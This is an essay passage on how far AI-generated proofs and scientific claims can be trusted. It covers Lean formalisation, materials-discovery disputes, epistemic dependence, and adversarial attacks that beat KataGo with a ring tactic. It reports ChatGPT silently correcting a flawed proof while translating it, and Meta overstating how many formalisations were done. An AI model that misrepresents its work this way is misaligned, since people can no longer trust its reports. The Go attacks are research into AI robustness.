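On 22 November a few of the longest checks were still running. Four days later Rubinstein reported that a shortened version, with identical theorem statements, had passed a five-hour check by a comparison program and all six kernels it used. All of them would have to have missed any remaining error, so there is no serious doubt that the hypothesis is true.

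### When the written proof is a different proof

The Riemann proof had no written version to compare it with. OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, announced in September 2026, came as both a paper and Lean code. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that the code gives no evidence about whether the paper's argument is correct.

When an AI system translates a written proof into Lean, it typically revises its attempt until Lean accepts it, but this does not ensure that the accepted proof follows the original. Bastounis and colleagues gave ChatGPT a flawed proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is wrong because at *x* = 0 the expression equals 1 and the product equals −1. When asked to translate this proof into Lean, ChatGPT used the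 correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and produced code that compiled. Someone who knew only that the code compiled could easily have concluded that the original proof was sound.

They found two mismatches of this kind in OpenAI's work. One concerns a lemma that limits the size of a function's derivatives. To control *m* derivatives of the output, the paper requires control of *m* + 4 derivatives of the input, but the Lean version requires *m* + 5, so it proves something weaker. The other concerns a limit on the effect of pressure in the fluid. The Lean version proves a different inequality by a different method that doesn't use a theorem the paper takes from the literature.

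Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code proves the main theorem, and they don't say that the paper contains a mistake. OpenAI could fairly reply that the extra derivative does little harm. The functions in that lemma have derivatives of every order, and the Lean proof of the theorem doesn't use the stronger version. The risk is that a mathematician might take the lemma from the paper and use it elsewhere, wrongly believing that a computer has checked it.

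Bastounis and colleagues also make a much more general claim, that no program can translate every mathematical text faithfully. Suppose a textbook defines a number as the smallest *n* for which some equation has no solution. If the equation has a solution for every *n*, the definition is meaningless. But the Lean function for the smallest member of a set returns 0 when the set is empty, so the translation may still compile. No program can always tell whether a suitable *n* exists. The general claim is correct, but I doubt it matters much in practice, since human translators face the same limit and ordinary papers rarely depend on such definitions.

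Ordinary carelessness is a bigger problem. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with about 45,000 checked declarations. It had relied mainly on other AI systems to judge whether the translations were faithful. Lean users soon began checking them. Meta had said that 56% of the target statements for one book were done, but a reader who went through them could not find one without a fatal error.

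### The dispute over the four-colour theorem

Mathematicians argued about unreadable proofs long before AI could write them. To prove the four-colour theorem in 1976, Appel and Haken first showed that every map must contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions. A computer then confirmed that none of these could occur in the smallest map that needs five colours, so no map needs five colours.

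In his 1979 paper, Tymoczko argued that the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem changed what mathematicians mean by a proof. A traditional proof is *surveyable*, meaning that a mathematician can read it from start to finish. Nobody could do that with the computer's part of this proof, so people who accept the theorem are relying on something like an experiment, in which someone ran a program and observed the result. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) similarly argues that mathematicians, in adapting to earlier technology, in effect moved their standards closer to those of the natural sciences.

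One can object that the difference is only a matter of degree. A person who checks a thousand-page proof by hand also relies on evidence, such as their memory of having checked page 12 and their record of not making mistakes. A proof's validity also doesn't depend on anyone having the patience to read it. I find this convincing about validity, but it doesn't answer the complaint that a proof nobody can survey doesn't explain anything.

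By 2005 Georges Gonthier had put the whole proof of the four-colour theorem into Coq, a proof assistant similar to Lean. People no longer had to trust a program written specially for the theorem, only a general checker that many others used. In his slides *The rise of formalism in mathematics*, Buzzard lists this among several formal proofs of the period and notes "very little reaction" from mathematicians. Perhaps they had stopped worrying about the theorem by then. Their response also fits Thurston's view that they had wanted an explanation, since the formal proof only gave them more assurance that the theorem was true.

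Appel and Haken knew why their strategy for the four-colour proof worked and left a long list of cases to the computer. The Riemann proof was harder to understand in this respect because, although Alpöge had an idea of the strategy, Claude had supplied much of the reasoning that connected its parts, in areas of mathematics he had not mastered.

### Whether a certificate is enough

Terence Tao made the case for understanding in a lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026, before the Riemann proof existed. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) starts with the simplest goal, solving as many problems as possible, and argues that it isn't enough. Somebody must also verify the solutions and explain them clearly. Other mathematicians must then absorb the ideas and use them in their own work. Finally, the result enters the textbooks with "its right proof rather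 than its first proof". Tao thinks this last and slowest stage is the most valuable.

These stages used to go together. A mathematician who solved a hard problem usually invented a technique, taught it to students and wrote about it, so the number of solved problems was a reasonable measure of progress. AI can raise that number without producing new techniques, teaching or writing. Tao calls the likely result "proof indigestion", in which proofs accumulate faster than people can verify, write up or use them.

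Even good writing may not solve this. In a human proof, an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark shows where the author struggled and where the reader should slow down. AI can remove these signs. Tao says that as a young man he came to understand how the mathematician Jean Bourgain thought by struggling through his difficult papers.

Tao (2026) wrote on 3 September, five days before OpenAI's announcement, that a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem would not radically change how people model the weather, because engineers already know how well their methods work. The problem was valuable mostly for the further mathematics it could inspire, and he warned that a solution produced mainly by AI might contaminate it as a source of such advances.

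He concludes that a proof no human can explain "should be viewed as incomplete, even if it has been formally verified", and that authors who can't give a clear, expert-level talk on a result shouldn't publish it.

The programmer Adam Langley takes nearly the opposite position. In *We have proof automation now* (2026), he writes that once a statement is correct, "the contents of its proof are irrelevant: only its existence matters". He was writing about proofs that software works, and he accepts that the contents can still matter, because engineers may have to adjust a proof when the software changes and a proof can be too complicated for the checker to handle.

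Langley is right for anyone who just wants to use a theorem, as the results that depended on the Riemann Hypothesis show. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) raises the possibility that AI might one day "solve" mathematics, as people say of chess and Go, if mathematics consisted only of true statements. But a mathematician who wants to adapt a proof to a new problem needs to know which parts of it matter, and a certificate doesn't show that.

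It is less clear that a person has to adapt the proof. Within ten days of Alpöge's release, the company Axiom had extended his method to the hypothesis for families of other number systems, according to McBurnett, though the extension still assumes three published theorems. If AI systems can reuse ideas that people don't yet understand, Tao's argument depends less on the progress of mathematics and more on what people want from it.

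Tao's rule about publication also has a drawback. Alpöge could not have given an expert-level talk on all of his proof, so on a strict reading he should have kept it to himself. Other people could not then have simplified or explained it, and they made more progress in the first ten days than he could have made alone.

### Explaining the Riemann proof

People can come to understand AI proofs that are obscure at first. After OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October, researchers posted simpler proofs within days, Lance Fortnow reported. In early November the startup Physical Superintelligence used AI to prove the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which limits the advantage of quantum computers on a broad class of problems. That proof also has a Lean certificate, and Scott Aaronson wrote that human experts had gone through and understood it.

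The Riemann proof started much further from that point. On the day it appeared, Tao ranked three new AI-assisted results by how "digested" they were in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A proof about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, came first because people could read it. A Navier–Stokes proof with a readable but unfinished write-up came second, and the Riemann proof came last. A few days later Buzzard said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

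The first big step was to shorten the proof. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a shorter version in two editions. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original. The readable edition, as they call it, has about 300,000 lines and a reading guide. Shortening a proof evidently removes a lot of waste, but past a certain point it also removes what a reader needs.

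People have also begun to write accounts in ordinary mathematical language. Michael Rubinstein followed his 265-page guide with a 45-page outline of the shortened proof. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University directed Claude in drafting a 73-page account, which lists the steps still taken on trust. Bartosz Naskręcki built an interactive atlas that links the argument to the Lean code line by line.

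These accounts raise the same problem that Bastounis and colleagues found in OpenAI's paper. AI systems helped write the accounts, and Lean has checked the code but not the English. A mathematician who learns the proof from one of these accounts still has to check that each step in the explanation is also in the Lean proof, or verify the step independently.

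## Scientific claims that only experiments can settle

A program can check the Riemann proof because the proof file contains all the information needed, but a claim about nature has to be tested by experiment. To find out whether a new alloy melts at 900 °C, somebody has to make it and heat it, which takes time and money. They can also draw the wrong conclusion, for example if they accidentally made a different alloy.

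Some claims take much longer to test than others. Forecasters can tell within days whether a hurricane forecast was right. It can take weeks or months to measure the structure of a protein, months to make and identify a new material, and years to learn whether a drug works.

### Hurricanes and proteins

Meteorologists score a forecast of a hurricane's path by measuring the distance between the predicted and observed positions of its centre at a given time. They score a forecast of its strength by comparing predicted and observed wind speeds. They average the errors over many forecasts because a single forecast may be right by luck.

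Three-day forecasts from Google DeepMind's hurricane model are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, according to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, hurricane specialist Michael Lowry covers the 2026 season up to 6 September. He reports that the model's five-day forecasts of storm paths had errors up to 30% smaller than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts. On storm strength, the two were about equally accurate.

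Protein shapes take longer to check. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Measuring that shape by X-ray crystallography can take years and cost about $100,000, according to *A new golden age of discovery* (2024). DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shape from the amino acid sequence, and its database has 200 million free predictions.

Since 1994 a regular contest called CASP has tested such programs on proteins whose structures laboratories have measured but not yet published, so nobody can look up the answers. For one of its main scores, judges lay the predicted structure over the measured one, find the percentage of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) of their measured positions, and average the four percentages. For example, 60%, 80%, 95% and 100% give a score of about 84. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 had a median score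 of 92.4, and the organisers regarded about 90 as comparable to an experimental result.

Not every AlphaFold prediction is as good as a measurement. In a 2024 paper, Terwilliger and colleagues compared the predictions directly with crystallographic data. Many matched closely, but some that AlphaFold had rated as very reliable differed from the data, for instance in how the parts of a protein sit relative to one another. The paper recommends treating the predictions as very useful hypotheses.

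### Two million crystals on a computer

Materials discovery has no contest like CASP, and two papers published on the same day in 2023 showed how much can go wrong without one. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) presented GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that predicts which crystals are stable.

A crystal tends to break down if its atoms could reach a lower energy by rearranging into other compounds. Suppose elements A and B can form AB, with an energy of −1.0 units per atom, or a mixture of A₂B and AB₂ with an average of −1.2. The mixture has the lower energy, so the calculation predicts that AB will break down. If no known alternative has a lower energy, the compound lies on the *convex hull*, and chemists count it as stable. The energies come from density functional theory, an approximate quantum-mechanical calculation that here assumes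 absolute zero.

GNoME creates candidates mostly by altering known crystals. A neural network estimates their energies, the slower calculation checks the promising ones, and the results become training data for the next round. Over six rounds, the share of selected structures that the calculation confirmed as stable rose from under 6% to over 80%. That figure measures how well the network's predictions match the calculation, not laboratory results. Rich Sutton's objection to simulators applies here because nothing in the loop could reveal an error in the calculation.

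The system found 2.2 million structures that were stable compared with those in earlier databases. Of these, 381,000 were still stable when compared with each other as well. Merchant and colleagues called this an order-of-magnitude expansion in known stable materials. Experimenters had independently made 736 of the predicted crystals. This is evidence that the method works, but it doesn't show what share of the rest would form, because chemists mostly attempt compounds they expect to be able to make.

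Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, looked for entries that were new, credible and useful, and found "scant evidence" of any. They picked ten entries at random and matched each to a known structure type. More than 41,000 entries, about 11% of the list, contain highly radioactive elements such as actinium and plutonium, which makes them unlikely to be practical.

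Cheetham and Seshadri's main complaint was that the list shows signs of artificial order throughout. In an ordered crystal, each kind of atom has its own positions, like the black and white squares of a chessboard. In a disordered one, two kinds of atom share the same positions at random. The calculations assume order, but heat favours disorder, especially between similar elements. The list's four most common symmetry types, which cover about a third of its entries, all lack a centre of symmetry. Among the 24 most common types in the main database of measured crystals, only one lacks such a centre, and it covers about 1% of that database. *Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions* (2026) reports that later studies also suggest most GNoME structures are prone to disorder.

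According to 404 Media's *Is Google's AI Actually Discovering 'Millions of New Materials?'*, Google DeepMind replied that it stood by all the paper's claims. It said that using known structures with different elements was part of the design, and pointed to the hundreds of predicted materials that other scientists had already made in laboratories.

### The robot laboratory

The other paper, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023), seemed to supply the missing experiments. It described the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley. The lab's targets came from a public database called the Materials Project, and the team cross-checked them against Google DeepMind's data. For each target, models trained on published research proposed up to five recipes. Robots mixed the powders, heated them and measured the products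 with X-rays. If less than half of a product was the target, another algorithm suggested a new recipe. The paper originally reported 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days.

A powdered crystal scatters X-rays most strongly at certain angles, which depend on how its atoms are arranged. To identify the crystal, software adjusts a model of its structure until the calculated peaks in scattering match the measured ones. A match isn't conclusive, because different crystals can produce nearly the same peaks.

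Within days, the chemist Robert Palgrave objected that some of the A-Lab's models looked nothing like the measurements and that some of the compounds were already known. According to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*, Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the Berkeley group, responded with more data. He conceded that a person could do a better analysis but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve.

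Palgrave and others then reanalysed the data in detail. Their paper, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), concluded that the A-Lab had made no new materials. They examined 43 claimed compounds, including two that people had helped to make, and found at least one error in 35 of the 36 that the A-Lab had classed as full successes. In 18 cases the model fitted the measurements very poorly. In 24 there was no evidence that the atoms were ordered as predicted, and a disordered version was already known.

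One target, Mg₃NiO₄, shows how such a mistake can happen. If its magnesium and nickel atoms were ordered as predicted, its X-ray pattern would have an extra peak at about 21 degrees, but the measured pattern has none. The crystal's repeating unit measures 4.203 ångströms in the sample, compared with 4.214 in magnesium oxide and 4.172 in nickel oxide. That is about a quarter of the way from magnesium oxide to nickel oxide, as you would expect from a random mixture with three magnesium atoms for every nickel atom. Chemists had studied such mixtures for years.

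X-rays can't always show whether a compound's atoms are ordered as predicted. Five of the compounds contain lead and antimony and are related to a pigment called Naples yellow. In one of them, the predicted order involves tin and antimony, which scatter X-rays almost identically because their atoms have 50 and 51 electrons. Leeman and colleagues describe A-Lab as the latest to rediscover this pigment, which has been rediscovered periodically since the ancient Egyptians used variants of it.

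The A-Lab team published a correction in January 2026, according to Dairaghi (2026) in *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals*. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explain that "new" had meant new to their prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound because it had been in the training data and reanalysed the other 40 by hand, confirming 36 and judging four inconclusive. These aren't the same 36 compounds that Leeman and colleagues discussed. The corrected paper reports 36 successes from 57 targets, counting partly disordered versions of a target as successes.

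### What failed

The A-Lab's clearest error was in how it defined "new". It counted a compound as new if the compound was missing from certain records, but those records were incomplete. *Geographic-style maps with a local novelty distance* reports a better check, an automatic search of the main database of measured crystals that found close matches for all 43 compounds within seconds.

The measurements were probably adequate in many cases, but the interpretation was too generous. Leeman and colleagues argue that anyone who claims a new material must also test whether known materials could explain the data. The two sides still disagree on this point. The corrected paper says that in each of its 36 successes the data fit well only if the target is present, while Leeman and colleagues found that known materials could explain most of the patterns.

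Many of the proposed combinations of elements do form a compound, but often without the predicted order. *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of how often such predictions succeed. The team melted together the ingredients of each of 34 compounds that three large databases listed as stable or nearly so. Only eight formed an ordered crystal of the kind they were looking for, and two of those didn't have the arrangement that the databases rated most stable. Three others were already in the literature. That leaves three compounds that were both new and in the arrangement rated most stable.

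The databases also disagree about the stability of 14 of the 31 targets that appear in more than one of them. Failing to make a compound in this experiment doesn't prove that it can't exist, since another method might work.

Di Gianluca and colleagues then looked for ways to choose better targets. Eleven of the 34 had a low predicted risk of disorder, a favourable energy in one database, and a structure that was stable in a simulation of its vibrations. Eight of those eleven formed, and none of the other 23 did. These criteria are promising, but the researchers chose them after seeing the results, so the success rate will probably be lower on new targets. Success also depends heavily on the kind of compound. They cite an earlier team that succeeded with 15 of 16 predictions in one well-understood chemical family, and another that failed with all 15 of its sulfides and selenides.

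### Why drugs take years

A drug trial needs many patients because some would recover without the drug. Suppose half would recover without it and 60% recover with it. The trial then needs nearly 400 patients in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with the usual 5% limit on false alarms. If the drug is meant to prevent deaths over five years, the trial also takes about five years. AI can help choose a better drug to test, but researchers still have to wait those five years to see whether it prevents deaths.

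### Grading an AI research agent

Some AI systems now produce whole reports of scientific claims. Kosmos, from the company Edison Scientific, receives a dataset and a research goal and works for up to 12 hours. In an average run it executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) had scientists grade 102 statements from three of the system's reports. The graders did their own analyses or literature searches, without seeing the code or papers Kosmos had cited.

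| Type of statement | Judged accurate | Number implied by the percentages |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
| Synthesis | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |
| All | 79.4% | 81 of 102 |

Synthesis statements interpret the data in light of the literature, so they are often the ones readers care about most. They were also the least reliable, but there were only 19 of them, so their true accuracy rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 80%. The developers chose the three reports themselves and describe them as representative.

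In one of their case studies, Kosmos's interpretation went further than the data. Kosmos analysed chemicals in the brains of mice whose bodies had cooled, and closely reproduced the findings of a human team. It concluded that the brain was recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA, and claimed to have ruled out that the brain was also making more of them from scratch. But the dataset recorded only how much of each chemical was present at one moment, which, as Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge, can't show how fast the brain was making it. Rereading the analysis wouldn't settle the question, which requires a different experiment.

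### When most proposals are false

Even a good filter can leave a laboratory with mostly false leads. Suppose an AI system makes 10,000 proposals, of which 1% are true, and a filter passes 90% of the true ones and 5% of the false ones.

- Of the 100 true proposals, 90 pass.
- Of the 9,900 false proposals, 495 pass.

In total, 585 proposals pass the filter, of which 90, or about 15%, are true. The filter rejects 95% of false proposals, but most of those that pass are still false because false proposals far outnumbered true ones at the start.

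A laboratory that can run 100 tests can expect to find one true proposal if it picks at random from the original list, and about 15 if it picks at random from the 585 that passed the filter. About 85 tests will still fail, and about 75 true proposals among the 585 will remain untested. Rejecting more false proposals would help more than keeping more true ones. If the filter passed only 2.5% of the false proposals, about 27 of the 100 tests would succeed. If it instead passed every true one, only about 17 would.

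The tests can also be wrong. Suppose they confirm every true proposal and 5% of the false ones. The laboratory would then announce about 15 real discoveries and four false ones, so roughly a fifth of its announcements would be wrong. That share would be higher if the test and the filter tend to make the same mistakes. The A-Lab ran some risk of this, because its software identified targets using X-ray patterns simulated from the predicted structures.

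Ten times as many proposals of the same quality wouldn't help this laboratory, because it could still run only 100 tests. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) says the biggest question that research agents raise for policymakers and science funders is how to validate the coming wave of AI-generated ideas.

Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the US and UK for *AI in Science*, a September 2026 study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving to later stages of research, such as testing. The survey relies on scientists' own impressions, and having more hypotheses doesn't necessarily mean having better ones.

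### Slow experiments as a brake

Silver and Sutton see a safety benefit in the delay. Even a well-designed drug needs real-world trials, so they suggest that the slowness of physical experience may act as "a natural brake" on AI self-improvement. In the same essay, they predict that agents learning from their own experiments could develop new materials and drugs at an unprecedented pace. Both could be true if research speeds up a great deal but still has to wait for the slowest tests.

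The need for experiments probably slows AI research itself the least, because an agent can test a new training method on a computer without waiting for a clinical trial or for a material to be made. Good predictions can also reduce the number of physical experiments people need, as AlphaFold's have for some uses of protein structures.

Slow tests restrain only people who wait for the results. The A-Lab took 17 days to produce its list of compounds, and the correction to the paper appeared more than two years after publication.

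## When it is reasonable to believe what nobody can check

Chemists could dispute the A-Lab's claims because they had its X-ray measurements. For other claims, there is nothing to examine. Suppose an AI system predicts that a certain volcano will erupt in 2060, or that a collider ten times the size of any existing one would produce a new particle. Nobody can check the first claim until 2060, or the second until someone pays for and builds the collider. Now suppose the system says that the number of fish in the Atlantic was even at noon on 1 January 1500. That is either true or false, but it seems that people can never check it, because nobody counted the fish and one more or fewer would probably have made no difference to any evidence that survives today.

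### Whether some truths are closed to people

People can be wrong when they say that something can never be checked. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that people would never learn the chemical composition of the stars. About 25 years later, Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen were identifying elements in the Sun from dark lines in its spectrum. The claim about the fish is more likely to remain uncheckable, because the information itself seems to be gone. But if it is gone, an AI system can't have it either, and its answer is only a guess. The troubling cases would be claims that an AI system has good grounds for but that people could never check, and it is much less obvious that any exist.

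The philosopher Colin McGinn's *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989) gives a reason to think that some theories may be beyond human understanding. He calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a theory if its ways of forming concepts can't lead it to understand that theory. Monkeys can grasp things that rats can't, and people can grasp things that monkeys can't, so it would be surprising if people could grasp everything. McGinn's main example is the explanation of how brains produce consciousness. Introspection shows us only our experiences and studying brains shows us only tissue, so he thinks neither can give us the concept that connects the two.

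The physicist David Deutsch takes the opposite view in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). With enough time and memory, any general-purpose computer can run any program that another one can. Deutsch argues that people are universal in a similar way when it comes to explanations. In his view, a machine might think faster and remember more, but people could in principle understand any explanation that it could.

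Neither argument is conclusive. Rats and monkeys can't write things down or invent algebra, so their limits may not imply similar limits in humans. On the other side, a person with a pencil and unlimited time could carry out every step of a neural network's calculation without seeing why the answer is right, so being able to run any program doesn't guarantee understanding. And even if people could understand an explanation in principle, nobody alive could finish it if it took 10,000 years to read.

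The dispute is about understanding, but checking a claim requires less than understanding it. Computers checked the Riemann proof before anyone understood it. Even if McGinn is right, people may be able to test the predictions of a theory they can't grasp. A truth would be permanently uncheckable only if people could follow no explanation of it and no test could expose the claim if it were false. There is no uncontroversial example of such a truth that a machine could know, and it is hard to see how anyone could confirm one. But if a check would take fifty years, someone who has to make a decision this year is in much the same position as if it would take forever, and can only suspend judgment or take the claim on trust.

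### Depending on experts

People already take most of what they believe on trust. In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher Hardwig (1985) describes such beliefs as cases where person B has good reasons to believe that person A has good reasons to believe something. B may not be able to understand A's reasons. Hardwig believes the theory of relativity, for example, but says he can't read the books and articles that support it.

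Hardwig argues that B's belief is still rational, and that thinking for yourself can be less rational than deferring. A patient who reads a little about an illness and diagnoses themselves will probably do worse than the doctor. He says a layperson can raise objections but has to let the experts judge them. You can reasonably refuse to defer mainly when the expert is lying, has a stake in the outcome, or is covering for colleagues.

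Scientists depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig describes a physics paper from 1983 with 99 authors. Building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took about 50 more. Five groups then went through more than two million pictures to find 47 events of the kind they were looking for. Many of the authors would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in the paper. Hardwig sees two ways to describe this. Either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or only the team as a whole knows it.

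He also makes the stranger claim that B's reasons are not evidence for what B believes, and only show that A knows what A is talking about. Almassi, in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, rejects this part of the argument and keeps the rest. A simple calculation supports Almassi. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that a mushroom is poisonous, and an expert who is right about 95% of mushrooms, poisonous or not, tells you that it is. You should now put the chance at 95%. The expert's statement moved your estimate so far that it would be odd to deny it was evidence.

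Hardwig is more convincing when he says that a chain of trust has to end with someone who has the evidence. If an AI system made the discovery, the chain may end with a program.

### Processes that nobody can follow

Somebody on the physics team presumably understood each part of the experiment. But Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, argues that large computer simulations take too many steps for any person or group to examine them all. He calls a process *epistemically opaque* to someone if they don't know every element of it that matters to whether its result is justified. It is *essentially* opaque to them if their nature makes it impossible to know every such element. A proof you haven't read yet is opaque to you, while a simulation with trillions of steps is essentially opaque to everyone. People then face what Humphreys calls the "anthropocentric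 predicament", the problem of how to evaluate methods that exceed their own abilities.

Humphreys was replying to Frigg and Reiss, two philosophers who hold that simulations raise few if any new philosophical problems. They are right that an equation means the same thing whether people solve it by hand or by computer, but people's grounds for believing the solution are different. Another philosopher, Julian Newman, blames opacity on bad software engineering, since people can inspect a well-designed program one module at a time. His argument applies better to simulations than to neural networks, because a network's parameters come from training and nobody divided them into modules with known functions.

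Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, accept that simulations are opaque but argue that people can still be justified in believing the results. Their view, *computational reliabilism*, is that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable simulation, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. They borrow an example from the philosopher Alvin Goldman. One lucky cup of espresso from a bad machine gives you no reason to expect another, but a reliable machine that makes you a good cup today will probably make you another tomorrow, and you don't have to know how the machine works to believe that.

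But you do need some reason to think it is reliable. Durán and Formanek list four sources of such reasons:

- Verification and validation test whether the program solves its equations correctly and whether its results match measurements.
- Robustness analysis tests whether differently built models agree. For example, two simulations of an epidemic in Italy closely agreed on its timing, though one of them infected 5–10% more of the population.
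- The methods used to build the simulation have a history of successes and failures.
- Experts can judge the assumptions and say what range of results to expect. Durán and Formanek think that this is rather weak evidence on its own.

These sources have to be reliable too, and Durán and Formanek admit that they can't say where the chain of justification ends.

Durán, in *Beyond Transparency*, extends the view from simulations to algorithms in general, and contrasts it with approaches that try to justify an algorithm's results by showing how it works inside. Koskinen, however, argues in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* that opaque AI systems don't fit philosophers' usual picture of science as a network of people who trust one another. A scientist who invents data can lose their career, but it is not clear what would play the same role for a program, or what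 it would mean to give a program the benefit of the doubt.

Humphreys later raised a different problem, which Durán has tried to answer. A face-recognition program that nearly always identifies the right suspect is reliable, but a single mistake could send an innocent person to prison. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* makes the related point that people responsible for such a system can't just assume its results are correct, because an error could have serious moral and legal consequences. The best response is probably to separate belief from action. We can believe the program is right despite a 0.1% chance of error, but that chance may still be too high to convict someone on its output alone.

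### What a thousand correct answers show

The history of successes is often the easiest of the four sources to use with an AI system. The argument is that the system was right whenever people could check, so it is probably right where they can't.

Suppose people check 1,000 of its answers and find no errors. If the system gets a fraction *q* of such questions wrong, and its errors are independent, the chance of a perfect record is (1 − *q*)¹⁰⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when

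*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

If a system gets all 1,000 checked answers right, you can rule out an error rate above about 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level. (The general rule is 3 divided by the number of checks.) This means that a system with a higher error rate would have produced such a clean record less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 0.3%, because that chance also depends on how reliable you thought the system was beforehand.

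Even an error rate of 0.3% would mean 3,000 errors in a million answers. Errors also add up when a conclusion depends on many answers. If a chain of reasoning has 500 steps, each with an independent 0.3% chance of being wrong, the chance that every step is right is only about 22%. To bring the limit down to one error in a million, people would need to check about three million answers without finding an error.

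All of this assumes that the unchecked questions resemble the checked ones. They often don't, because people check what is easy to check. Suppose 90% of the questions are easy to check and the system always gets them right, while the other 10% are hard to check and it gets 30% of those wrong. If people can check only the easy ones, they will find no errors however many they check, but the system's true error rate will be 3%, ten times the supposed limit.

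### A flaw in superhuman Go programs

Go programs had an excellent record. KataGo, a free program that learns through self-play much as AlphaZero did, came out in 2019, and many professionals and amateurs have used it to analyse their games. It is still extremely strong. Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it two games to one in July 2026, as 강 (2026) reported in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*, but he had a two-stone handicap in his favour, according to 羊城晚报's *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026).

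Yet Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, had trained a program that beat KataGo in 97% of games but lost to human amateurs. They modified self-play so that the program played only against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could query KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see the network's parameters. Training took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

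The earliest attacker that Wang and colleagues trained got KataGo, playing without search, to pass too soon, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. They blocked this with a rule about when KataGo could pass, then trained another attacker. This one got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often fell only one move before the capture.

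Giving KataGo more time to search helped but didn't solve the problem. When it ran ten million simulations per move, which would take over an hour on a good home computer, it still lost 72% of 50 games. A Go expert on the team learned the trick from the attacker's games and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of the time against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, whereas Shin had needed two extra stones himself to win an ordinary match.

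KataGo's developer suggested an explanation in a comment on *Go has been un-solved*. A group of stones survives only if it touches enough empty points, and the network may have learned a shortcut for counting them that works in more than 99.9% of cases but fails on rings. If that is right, a test of 1,000 random positions could easily have missed the flaw, even though an opponent could deliberately exploit it. A shortcut that works exactly 99.9% of the time has about a 37% chance of passing that test without an error.

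Comparing programs would not have exposed the flaw either, because the ring attack also works against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and several other superhuman programs. They learned in similar ways, so they had similar weaknesses. Robustness analysis is reliable only to the extent that the models differ.

### Attempts to repair it

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began adding ring positions to the program's training games. The retrained program defended well against the original attacker. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues then trained new attackers against this defence and two others.

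| Defence | New attacker's win rate | KataGo-style program's search per move |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 version | 65% | 4,096 simulations |
| The same with more examples, May 2024 version | 56% | 65,536 simulations |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | 42% | 65,536 simulations |
| A different type of neural network | 78% | 65,536 simulations |

These attackers all used variants of the ring. People can see that the variants are similar, and beginners can easily learn to defend against them, but the programs apparently didn't learn what the variants have in common. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. This attack beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games at 512 simulations per move, though it worked less well against deeper search.

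The defences did increase the computation needed for an attack. After nine rounds of repair, one newly trained attacker won 81% of games at 512 simulations per move but only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues think a much larger and more varied set of attacks might eventually produce a secure program.

They suspect that self-play is part of the cause. A program that plays only against itself gains little from exploring strategies that neither side would play, so it may never face the kind of weak, strange play that beat KataGo.

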